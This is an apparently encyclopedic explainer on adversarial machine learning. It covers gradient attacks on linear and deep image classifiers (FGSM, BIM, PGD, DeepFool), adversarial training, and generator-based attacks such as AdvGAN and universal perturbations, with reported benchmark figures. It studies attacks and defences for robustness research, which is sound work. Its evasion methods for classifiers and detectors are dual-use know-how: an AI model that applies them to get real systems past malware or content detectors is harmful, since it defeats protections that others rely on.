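# Generative models in attacks on and defences of deep and linear classifiers

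## What is a decision boundary, and how is it attacked?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail for an email, or one of a thousand kinds of object for a photograph. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can choose inputs that make a classifier err, and how its designer can respond. Much of the early work concerned spam filters and malware detectors, which people have always tried to evade. Interest widened after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a barely perceptible change to a photograph could make a leading image classifier give a wrong answer. They named the altered images *adversarial examples*. Both attackers and defenders have since adopted generative models, which produce data instead of labelling it. Attackers train them to produce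 adversarial inputs, and defenders use them to clean inputs before classification, to supply extra training data or as classifiers.

Most classifiers compute a number, the *score*, and use it to choose a class. With two classes, a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the chosen class changes, which in the two-class case are the inputs with a score of zero. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has moved across this boundary without changing its true class. For example, an attacker might add faint grey specks to a handwritten 3 so that the classifier labels it as another digit, even though it is still a 3.

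Nobody can write "without changing its true class" as a formula, so researchers usually substitute a *perturbation budget*, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The Euclidean norm, or 2-norm, is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. The max norm is the largest change to any single feature, so a max-norm budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1. A large enough budget, however, lets the attacker erase the true class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey. Other kinds of data have constraints that no norm expresses. An attacker editing a malicious PDF file cannot simply remove content, and adding content may change several features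 together, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013) note in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*.

### The distance to a straight boundary

A *linear classifier* scores an input by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight, then adding up the results and a constant. The score is f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b the constant. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both have this form but differ in how training picks w and b. The boundary w·x + b = 0 is a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. Because the boundary is flat, an attacker can calculate the best attack exactly.

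Suppose the attacker adds a change r to the input. The score becomes w·x + b + w·r, so the change reaches the boundary when w·r cancels the old score. How large r must be depends on the norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is at most ‖w‖₂ ‖r‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the 2-norm of the weights, and it attains that value only when r points along w. The shortest Euclidean distance to the boundary is therefore

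|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

The change that covers it is r = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖₂², the perpendicular from the input onto the boundary.

Under a max-norm budget the best direction is different. Each feature may move by at most ε, so feature i can shift the score by at most ε|wᵢ|. If the score is positive, the attacker gets the full contribution from every feature by lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Together they shift the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁, the 1-norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest budget that reaches the boundary is

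|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

Multiplying w and b by ten changes neither distance, since numerator and denominator grow together. A high score is thus no protection in itself.

Take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It has 784 features, each between 0 and 1. Let every weight be +0.05 or −0.05 and let the score be 3, which logistic regression translates into a probability of about 95%. The 1-norm is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, so a change of 3/39.2 ≈ 0.077 per pixel brings the image to the boundary, and anything beyond that flips the answer. The 2-norm is 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, which gives a Euclidean distance of about 2.14. Since all the weights have the same size, both calculations lead to the same altered image. (They ignore that a pixel already at 0 cannot go lower. If half of the changes ran into such a limit, the attacker would need about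 twice the budget.)

If each of the 784 changes instead has a random sign, their effects mostly cancel. The shift in the score then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.077 × 1.4 ≈ 0.11, so reaching the boundary would take a shift 28 standard deviations from the mean. With equal weights, this number of standard deviations is the square root of the number of features, so it grows with the size of the input. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features, it is about 388.

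*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its *linear explanation* of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. In a space of many dimensions, changes too small to matter in any one feature add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images, and 99% of them after a signed change of 0.25 per pixel, although people can still read the altered digits easily. Szegedy and colleagues had already compared adversarial changes with random noise on a linear classifier for all ten digits. Adversarial images with an average distortion of 0.062 reduced its accuracy to zero, but it still classified 84% of images correctly under random noise of 0.3, nearly five times as strong.

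With more than two classes, a linear classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A flat boundary separates the current class from each rival. The distance from the input to each boundary is the difference between the two classes' scores divided by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors, and the attacker moves the input toward the nearest boundary. The attacker can also continue past it, since a designer could undo a bare crossing by adjusting the threshold slightly. *AdversariaLib* (2016), a software library for such tests, includes a demonstration on a linear SVM in which an image of a 3 is first classified as a 7 when the score reaches zero, and further steps then move it deeper into the region classified as 7.

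### Following the gradient across a curved boundary

A deep neural network stacks layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear function after each. Its boundary is curved, so no simple formula gives an input's distance from it. Close to a given input, however, the score is roughly linear, and its *gradient*, the list of rates at which the score changes with each feature, takes the place of w. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes this gradient. Most attacks follow the gradient of the *loss* L(x, y), the quantity that training reduces, which is high when the classifier gives the true class y a low probability.

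The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues makes the max-norm step of the linear case once, at full size:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

For logistic regression this is the exact optimum, because the gradient of the loss is a multiple of w. For a network it relies on the boundary staying roughly straight over the distance ε, but it often works. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM caused an error rate of 99.9% in a softmax classifier, the multi-class version of logistic regression, and 89.4% in a maxout network, a deep network made of piecewise linear units.

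Many short steps follow a bend better than one long step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the *basic iterative method* (BIM) in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. BIM takes a small signed step, clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. With pixel values from 0 to 255, they moved each pixel by 1 per step and used 20 steps for a budget of 16. They tested it against the Inception v3 network on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection of everyday images. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets added little until ε reached 32. BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48, and the pictures stayed recognisable. The same loop can also lower the loss for a wrong class that the attacker chooses, which makes the attack *targeted*.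 An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) adds a random starting point within the budget. After each step it *projects*, returning to the nearest permitted input. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), another software library, implements BIM as max-norm PGD with the random start switched off. Random starts let a tester check whether the attack got stuck. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, but allowed that isolated and far more damaging inputs may exist.

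*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the Euclidean distance formula to look for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, rather than the most damaging change within a fixed limit on its size. At each step it treats the network as linear, moves the input the calculated distance to the boundary, and recalculates from the new point. FGSM needed changes roughly four to five times as large as DeepFool's on small images, and 13 and 25 times as large on two ImageNet networks. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because it measures changes in the Euclidean norm and FGSM is a max-norm attack. Even so, a designer who judged the distance to the boundary by FGSM alone would think these networks much safer than they are.

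*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested its premise by computing exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to the next. The original image and its FGSM counterpart lay in different pieces, and the network was significantly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. So the success of FGSM does not show that deep networks are nearly linear. The linear explanation still holds for linear classifiers, but it only partly explains why FGSM works on deep ones.

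Gradients can also mislead an attacker far from real data, where the score is more or less arbitrary because no training example constrained it. Biggio and colleagues observed that an attack which only lowers the score of a malicious sample can drift into such a region and get stuck without evading detection. They added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate samples, measured with a kernel density estimate, which is an average of small bumps centred on those samples. The attacker may then have to change more features but is more likely to succeed. The estimate is a crude model of how legitimate data are distributed, and so a step towards using generative models.

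### What the attacker knows

FGSM, BIM and PGD need gradients, so in their plain form they require a *white-box* setting, where the attacker knows the target's architecture and all its parameters. In a *black-box* setting, the attacker can choose inputs but sees only the target's answers to them. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) places a *grey-box* setting in between, where the attacker knows, for instance, the architecture but not the weights. In a *semi-white-box* setting, the attacker needs access to the target's internals while training an attack generator, but not once the trained generator can produce changes on its own.

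Black-box attacks commonly rely on *transfer*, the tendency of an adversarial example for one model to fool another. The attacker trains a *surrogate model*, attacks it with white-box methods and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the target. Biggio and colleagues recommend training the surrogate on the target's own labels when the attacker can get them. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), attackers using this method could reliably evade SVMs without knowing their exact decision function.

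Adversarial images transfer unevenly between models. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST by making images for one model and feeding them to others. Two of their linear classifiers differed only in how heavily training penalised large weights. Network A had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and network B had two of 200.

| Source of the distortion | Average distortion | Error, linear (light penalty) | Error, network A | Error, network B |
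|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on linear, light penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Attack on linear, heavy penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% |
| Attack on network A | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% |
| Attack on network B | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 15.6% | 5% | 4.3% |

Images distorted just enough to fool the lightly penalised linear classifier rarely fool the networks, but those made for the heavily penalised one, with more than twice the distortion, fool them almost half the time. The larger distortion explains part of this difference. The researchers also trained two networks on separate halves of the data and tested each on adversarial images made for the other. In one such test, the network misclassified 5.9% of the images. That rose to 43% when the researchers scaled the distortion up to 0.1, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength.

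Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so a step against one set of weights also goes against the other. In their tests, when a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near stored templates and is much less linear, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. This lower agreement fits their explanation, though they concede that the explanation does not account for every shared mistake.

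### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. *Robust accuracy* is the share it gets right under a stated attack and budget. For a linear classifier with labels y = +1 and −1, robust accuracy can be calculated exactly, because an input withstands every max-norm attack of size ε if and only if y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖₁. For a deep network, a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, since a better attack may lower it. A network that Mądry and colleagues hardened on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, reached 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. It reached 64.2% against PGD examples made on an independently trained copy, so a black-box test alone would have overstated its robustness. When a defence is placed in front of the classifier, a fair test also requires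 an *adaptive attack*, which takes the defence into account.

That network had undergone *adversarial training*, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples made against it during the training. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the parameters of the classifier and δ for the change to the input. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice each round runs PGD against the current network and then adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the altered images their original labels.

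Logistic regression needs no PGD for this, because the worst change is known. It lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, and the loss becomes

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

Training now penalizes a large 1-norm, except on inputs that already lie far on the correct side of the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues contrast this with the ordinary penalty on the 1-norm, which always applies. But a linear classifier can only tilt or shift its flat boundary, so it cannot protect every input if no plane separates the boxes of size ε around the two classes. A large enough deep network can bend its boundary around the boxes. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up assigning every input to the same class.

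Robustness also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. By training on FGSM examples, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the FGSM error rate of a maxout network from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, as expected, because random signs tend to cancel. In 2017, however, Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples fits only that narrow set and has no robustness against PGD. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, their PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on a scale of 255, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, about eight points below the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training.

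### Four kinds of network that produce data

FGSM, BIM and PGD work on one input at a time. The attacker can also train a network to produce adversarial examples, and most such schemes borrow from four designs: plain autoencoders, variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) defines a *generative model* as one that estimates the distribution its training data came from and provides a way to sample new data from it. All of these designs except the plain autoencoder meet this definition.

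An *autoencoder* consists of an encoder, which compresses an input x into a short vector, the *latent code*, and a decoder, which rebuilds an input x′ from the code. Training adjusts both to minimise the reconstruction error ‖x − x′‖². The output is a near copy of the input, without the detail that the code was too short to hold. Training does not determine which codes are plausible, so a code picked at random may decode to a blurry image. Catak, Sivaslioglu and Sahinbas (2020), in *A Generative Model Based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning*, still call the autoencoder generative, although they use it only to rebuild inputs for a classifier. Bauer and Bindschaedler acknowledge that one can sample from an autoencoder given an adequate distribution of codes, but that distribution must be supplied separately.

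The encoder of a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) outputs a mean and a spread for the code instead of a single point. During training, the decoder reconstructs the image from a code drawn from that range. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for codes that depart from a standard Gaussian distribution. To generate a new image, the user draws a code from the Gaussian and runs the decoder on it. The generated images tend to be blurry.

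A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns a random latent code into an image, and a discriminator, which receives a real or generated image and estimates which it is. It has no encoder. Training makes the discriminator better at telling real images from generated ones, and the generator better at producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator alone can produce an image from random numbers in one pass. Training is delicate because neither network may get far ahead of the other, and it can lead to *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces a few convincing images over and over.

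A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. Each training step adds Gaussian noise of a randomly chosen strength to a real image and adjusts a network to predict that noise from the noisy image and the strength. To produce a new image, the user starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, subtracting a little of the predicted noise each time. One sample usually takes tens to hundreds of passes through the network, whereas a GAN needs only one.

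## How does a generator learn to produce perturbations?

An attacker who uses PGD has to run the gradient steps again for each new input. The attacker can instead train a generator in advance, by passing many inputs through the generator and the target classifier and adjusting the generator until its outputs fool the classifier. Each new input then needs only one forward pass through the generator. *A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025) describes the use of generative networks for this purpose as a recent trend, though the practice goes back at least to 2017.

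### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g, called an ATN, to turn an image x into an adversarial version g(x) of the same size. They trained a separate ATN for each target class t by minimising, over many images,

β · d(g(x), x) + d(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t)),

where d is a Euclidean loss and f(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities. The first term keeps the output close to the original image. The second pulls the classifier's answer towards a desired list r. To build r, Baluja and Fischer took the probabilities for the original image, raised the entry for t to 1.5 times the largest entry, and rescaled the list so that it added up to one. If the classifier ranks the classes for a handwritten 3 as 3, 8, 5 and the target is 7, the desired ranking begins 7, 3, 8, 5. Keeping the rest of the ranking discourages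 changes larger than the attack needs.

Backpropagation carries the error through the fixed classifier to the generator, and only the generator's weights change. The attacker needs no true labels, because the desired list comes from the classifier's outputs.

The weight β controls how strongly the loss penalizes changes to the image. On MNIST, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the share of images for which a fully connected generator produced the target class from 69.1% to 95.9%, but made the digits harder to read. This loss does not limit the size of the perturbation, so these rates cannot be compared with those of FGSM or PGD at a given ε. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) also point out in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* that changes without a fixed bound might be detectable.

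Baluja and Fischer tried two generator designs on ImageNet photographs, with the Inception ResNet v2 network as the target. One rebuilt the whole image, as an autoencoder does, and the other produced only a change to add to it. The rebuilding generators succeeded on 56.6% to 92.1% of test images, depending on the architecture and the target class. The change-only generators succeeded on 43.2% to 85.6% when the target class was binoculars, soccer ball or zebra, but almost never when it was volcano. They also learned to mostly ignore their input. One added nearly the same fragment of a soccer ball to the lower left corner of every photograph.

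### AdvGAN: fooling, realism and size

A Euclidean penalty is a poor measure of whether an image looks natural. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, therefore added a discriminator. Hu and Tan had already used a GAN against malware detectors, whereas this method, AdvGAN, is meant for images. Its generator G takes an image x and outputs a change G(x). The altered image x + G(x) then goes to the target classifier f and to the discriminator D. Three losses, each averaged over the training images, guide the generator:

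- *Fooling*: L_adv = ℓ(x + G(x), t), the classifier's loss for the target class t. It is low when the classifier assigns the altered image to t.
- *Realism*: L_GAN = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))), where D outputs the estimated probability that an image is an original.
- *Size*: L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), which is zero until the change exceeds a chosen length c and then grows with the excess.

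The total loss is L = L_adv + αL_GAN + βL_hinge, where α and β set the relative weights. The generator minimises L and the discriminator maximises it, so training alternates between them. The generator first produces perturbations for a batch of images. Training then updates the discriminator to better separate the original images from the perturbed ones, and updates the generator using gradients that flow back through the discriminator and the classifier. The classifier stays fixed throughout. The originals come from the true class of the image under attack. Otherwise, a generator trained to make the classifier label a 3 as a 7 could pass the discriminator by drawing a convincing 7, which would no longer be an adversarial example.

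The size loss is only a soft limit, so Xiao and colleagues also capped the max-norm of all changes in their comparisons at 0.3 on MNIST and 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. They then tested each loss's contribution on MNIST. With the fooling loss and a plain penalty on the length of the change, the attack succeeded on 86.2% of images. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1%, and adding the realism loss raised it to 98.3%. The first gain makes sense because a plain penalty keeps shrinking changes that are already small enough, while the hinge leaves them alone.

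The second gain, in success rate, is more surprising. A realism loss places an extra demand on the generator, so at a perfect optimum it could not improve the other two losses. It must have made training easier or helped the generator handle images outside its training set. Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results from a similar combination, but they used it to produce a single pattern for all images, which cannot blend into any particular one. The evidence that a discriminator improves the success rate is therefore weak.

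The discriminator's benefit for appearance has more direct support. Xiao and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a perturbation budget of 0.01 and succeeded on all 100 test photographs. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each original next to its adversarial version and asked which looked more realistic. The workers picked the adversarial version in 49.4% of 500 choices, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But 0.01 is a small budget, and the study did not test images altered by FGSM or PGD for comparison, so it does not show how much of the realism came from the discriminator.

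### Attacking a hidden classifier through a surrogate

For the black-box setting, Xiao and colleagues trained the generator on a surrogate f of the hidden target b. In *static distillation*, the attacker submits images to the target, records its outputs and trains the surrogate to reproduce them by minimising the cross-entropy between f(x) and b(x). The attacker then trains the generator against the surrogate, which stays fixed.

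The surrogate has learned to match the target only on ordinary images, but the generator looks for inputs just across the surrogate's decision boundary, where the two models may well differ. *Dynamic distillation* corrects this by alternating two steps. The attacker first updates the generator against the current surrogate, then submits the newly generated images to the target and trains the surrogate on the target's outputs for both the new and original images. When the generator finds a weakness that only the surrogate has, the next surrogate update removes it.

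| Target | Data | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success, static | Attack success, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | MNIST | 99.0% | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Model B | MNIST | 99.2% | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Model C | MNIST | 99.1% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The surrogate for the MNIST tests had the architecture of model C, which probably explains why static distillation worked well against model C and poorly against model A. Dynamic distillation almost removed the difference. The method still depends on transfer, although Xiao and colleagues present it as a black-box attack that does not, because every gradient comes from the surrogate and the resulting images have to work on another model. Querying the target during training makes the transfer more reliable, but the target has to keep returning outputs,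 including for thousands of adversarial inputs.

### Results against hardened classifiers

These success rates, all from 2018, are for classifiers without a defence. Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on adversarially trained models, but with an *unaware attacker*, who does not know that a defence exists. They trained the generator against the original model and submitted its images to the hardened versions. Success fell to between 5.6% and 18.7% on MNIST, and to between 13.9% and 29.5% on CIFAR-10. FGSM and a slower attack that optimises each image separately also mostly failed, and AdvGAN beat both in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was model B after training on iterative attacks, where FGSM reached 9.0% and AdvGAN 6.6%. Part of the remaining success on CIFAR-10 may be ordinary error, since hardened networks tend to misclassify more clean images.

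Xiao and colleagues write that AdvGAN achieved 88.93% accuracy in the semi-white-box setting and 92.76% in the black-box setting on a public MNIST challenge, for which Mądry's group had released a hardened model. These figures are the hardened model's accuracy under attack, not the attack's success rate, so the attacks caused errors on about 11% and 7% of the images. The table with the first figure lists the model's accuracy under each attack and counts the lowest value as the best attack. The second figure makes sense only if read the same way, because otherwise the attack would have done better without access to the model than with it.

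### What there is to learn against a linear classifier

Against a two-class linear classifier, the ideal output of a generator has a simple formula. The classifier is right when the *margin* y(w·x + b) is positive, where y is the true class, +1 or −1. After the generator adds G(x), the margin is

y(w·x + b) + y w·G(x).

The generator can influence only the second term. Under a max-norm budget, the signed step from the previous section lowers it the most, so the best output is

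G(x) = −yε · sign(w).

The input x does not appear on the right-hand side, so all inputs of a class need the same change, and the generator only has to learn one fixed pattern per class. This remains true with pixel limits, because adding the pattern and then clipping the result to the permitted range still gives the best permitted image.

A generator can learn the pattern through ordinary training. The simplest generator for class +1 outputs the same list p of adjustable numbers for every input. With logistic regression as the target, the attacker minimises log(1 + exp(m)), where m is the margin after the perturbation is added. The gradient of this loss with respect to p is σ(m)·w, where σ(m) is the probability that the classifier then assigns to the true class. This probability varies between images but is always positive, and w is fixed, so every training step lowers the entries of p that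 have positive weights and raises those with negative weights, until each reaches the limit of ε.

For the classifier with 784 weights of ±0.05 from the previous section, the pattern at ε = 0.1 shifts every score by 3.92. This changes the predicted class of every image that logistic regression classifies correctly with a probability below about 98%. The generator must still choose between the two patterns. It can do so by computing the sign of the score from the input, which gives the true class whenever the classifier is right. A targeted generator doesn't need the sign, because it always pushes the score in the same direction.

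With ten classes, the most efficient change for moving an input from class k across its boundary with class t is ε·sign(w_t − w_k), where w_t and w_k are the weights of the two classes. There are 90 such patterns, one for each ordered pair of classes. An untargeted generator also has to pick the rival class that is easiest to reach from the given input, so its output depends on the input, but only through the choice of pattern.

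When the classifier's boundary is curved, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so the generator has to learn a function that maps each image to a suitable change. It applies this function to a new image without computing the classifier's gradient there, so it may go wrong on images unlike those in its training set. If the gradients at most images have a large part in common, however, a fixed pattern can still produce much of the effect. This fits Baluja and Fischer's change-only generators, which added almost the same soccer ball to every image.

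The realism loss makes the generator's output depend on the input even when the classifier is linear. A fixed pattern on every image would be easy for a discriminator to detect, so the generator has to place its changes where real images vary, such as the strokes of a digit. Xiao and colleagues observed that their black-box MNIST examples somewhat highlight the original digit. Adapting the perturbation to the input makes the altered image less conspicuous, but against a linear classifier it can only weaken the attack at a given ε, because any departure from −yε·sign(w) in a feature with a non-zero weight reduces the shift in the score.

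### One pattern for every image

A *universal perturbation* is a single pattern that fools a classifier on most images when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the first ones for deep networks by using DeepFool to compute a change for each image in a set and adding the changes up. Poursaeed and colleagues instead trained a generator. They fed it a fixed image of random noise, scaled its output down to the perturbation budget, added the result to many photographs and adjusted the generator to raise the classifier's loss on all of them.

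With a max-norm budget of 10 out of 255, their pattern changed VGG-16's predictions on 83.7% of ImageNet validation photographs and VGG-19's on 80.1%. The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 78.8% and 77.8%. Under a Euclidean budget, however, the older method did better on ResNet-152, with 88.5% against 79.5%.

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained generators that receive the photograph and can adapt the change to it. At the same budget of 10, this raised the rate on Inception v3 from 82.7% to 98.3% but lowered it on VGG-16 from 83.7% to 80.8%. Such a generator could ignore the photograph and output the universal pattern, so the lower rate on VGG-16 reflects imperfect training rather than a limit of the method. Adapting to the photograph helped most in targeted attacks on Inception v3, where it raised the average share of photographs given the intended answer from 52.0% with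 universal patterns to 89.1%, over ten random target classes.

*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) introduced a similar generator at about the same time. Its training objective includes the size of the change, whereas Poursaeed and colleagues control the size by scaling. The generator takes a random vector as input, and each new vector gives a new pattern. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes this as the main advantage over the original method, which finds one pattern per run. A defender who blocks a known pattern has not blocked the rest. But patterns that work for every image also give a defender a stable target for training. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) cites experiments by Mummadi, Brox and Metzen in which adversarial training was surprisingly effective against them.

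### Transfer to other models and other data

The first generators transferred poorly to classifiers they were not trained against. Baluja and Fischer trained one that fooled its MNIST target 82.5% of the time but four other classifiers only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time. Its success rate was 15.7% on a network that differed from the target only in its random starting weights. Training a generator against three classifiers at once raised its success rates on two classifiers not used in training to 34.7% and 64.1%.

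*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2019) replaced the ordinary fooling loss, which depends only on the classifier's scores for the altered image, with a *relativistic* loss. It applies the cross-entropy to the difference between the scores for the altered and clean images, so it rewards the generator for how far the true class's score falls. For a generator trained against ResNet-152, this loss raised the share of images whose classification changed from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121.

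The linear case suggests why such a loss might reduce the dependence on particular training data. For a linear classifier, the clean image's score cancels out, and the difference between the scores of the perturbed and clean images is w·G(x). A generator with a fixed pattern would therefore learn the same pattern from any set of images. Deep networks are not linear, but Naseer and colleagues found something comparable when they trained generators on paintings, comics or chest X-rays and used them to attack classifiers of everyday photographs. A generator trained on comics against VGG-16 changed 99.6% of VGG-19's predictions on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 10.

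VGG-16 and VGG-19 have similar architectures, though. On ResNet-152, the generators trained against VGG-16 had success rates of 47.9% to 58.2%, below the 63.4% of the universal pattern of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. In a harder test, the surrogate was a network trained to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, so neither the surrogate nor its classes were related to ImageNet. The generators then changed 40.8% to 48.5% of VGG-19's answers, compared with 23.6% for random noise of the same size. The paper's conclusion mentions a success rate of about 88%, but that is for a budget of 32, at which noise alone changes 61% of VGG-19's answers. Some transfer across unrelated data does occur, but it is much weaker than the headline figures suggest.

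Targeted transfer is harder because the attacked model has to give one particular wrong answer. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trains a generator so that a fixed network's outputs for the altered images resemble its outputs for a set of real images of the target class. The generator has to match both the overall distribution of that class and the similarities between neighbouring samples. Training needs 1,300 images of the target class but not their labels.

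*NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) retested several generators on a much wider range of models. All attacks used VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10. On 16 convolutional networks, the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues changed 59.2% of answers on average, and the generator of Naseer and colleagues changed 60.9%. The best earlier generator, which disturbs the activations in a middle layer of the surrogate instead of its final answer, reached 71.5%. Nakka and Alahi noticed that such generators add nearly the same texture to every image. In one example, about 83% of the 512 channels in the attacked layer barely changed, while a few channels that respond to circular textures changed a lot.

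They therefore trained a separate generator for each channel. They tried all 512 for 15 minutes each, or 128 hours in total, then fully trained the 40 that transferred best to a held-out network. The best generator averaged 84.0% on the convolutional networks. On seven transformers, which unlike VGG-16 process an image as a sequence of patches, it averaged only 25.0%, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier generator. If the attacker may submit ten versions of each image from ten generators and needs only one to work, the averages rise to 93.9% and 44.9%.

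*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (October 2026) tested another kind of transfer. Its attack, Tricker, targets detectors that separate real photographs from generated ones. Tricker is trained on images from one image generator and then has to disguise images from another that was not used in training. This often worked, which suggests that Tricker had found weaknesses of the detector rather than quirks of one image source. However, a detector called D³ resisted the attack well on images from BigGAN.

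### Speed against strength

Xiao and colleagues generated 1,000 AdvGAN examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for the attack that optimises each image. These times exclude training the generator. Poursaeed and colleagues report 0.28 milliseconds per image for Inception v3. In *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, Yu, Song and Lu (2019) used a generator that starts from random noise and measured 13 milliseconds per example, compared with 53 for FGSM. Their FGSM time per example is almost a thousand times that of Xiao and colleagues, so such timings depend heavily on the hardware, batch size and implementation, and are worth comparing only within one study.

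Whether training a generator saves time depends on the attack it replaces. An attack that takes three hours for 1,000 images spends about 11 seconds on each, so a generator that took an hour to train would save time after about 330 images. Compared with FGSM, which takes 0.06 milliseconds per image, it would save time only after tens of millions. A trained generator can also attack new inputs after the attacker loses access to the classifier and its gradients.

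In strength, a generator has a ceiling. At a given budget and with full access to the classifier,

average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ] ≥ average over x of L(x + G(x), y)

for every generator G that keeps to the budget, since the left side already uses the worst change for each input. Against a two-class linear classifier, the two sides are equal for the pattern −yε·sign(w), and the generator loses nothing. Against a deep network, it loses whatever its size and training keep it from learning. PGD may not find the worst change either, so a generator can beat a particular PGD run. On the public MNIST challenge, AdvGAN left the hardened model with a lower accuracy than the PGD attack in the same table, 88.93% against 93.79%. But the strongest attack of Mądry and colleagues brought a network trained in the same way down to 89.3%, which suggests that a more thorough search for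 each image would have closed most of that gap. Someone who measures robust accuracy with a generator alone thus risks overstating it.

The inequality does not apply to transfer, where the attacker optimises against one model and attacks another. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that optimise each input on a ResNet-50 surrogate. BIM fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, while single-step FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%. Fitting a change closely to one model can therefore make it less useful against others. A generator may avoid some of this overfitting because it has to find changes that work on thousands of images. In the tests of Naseer and colleagues at a budget of 16, a generator trained on paintings against Inception v3 fooled three other ordinary networks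 on at least 98.9% of images, while the best attack on individual images reached 59.2% to 75.2%.

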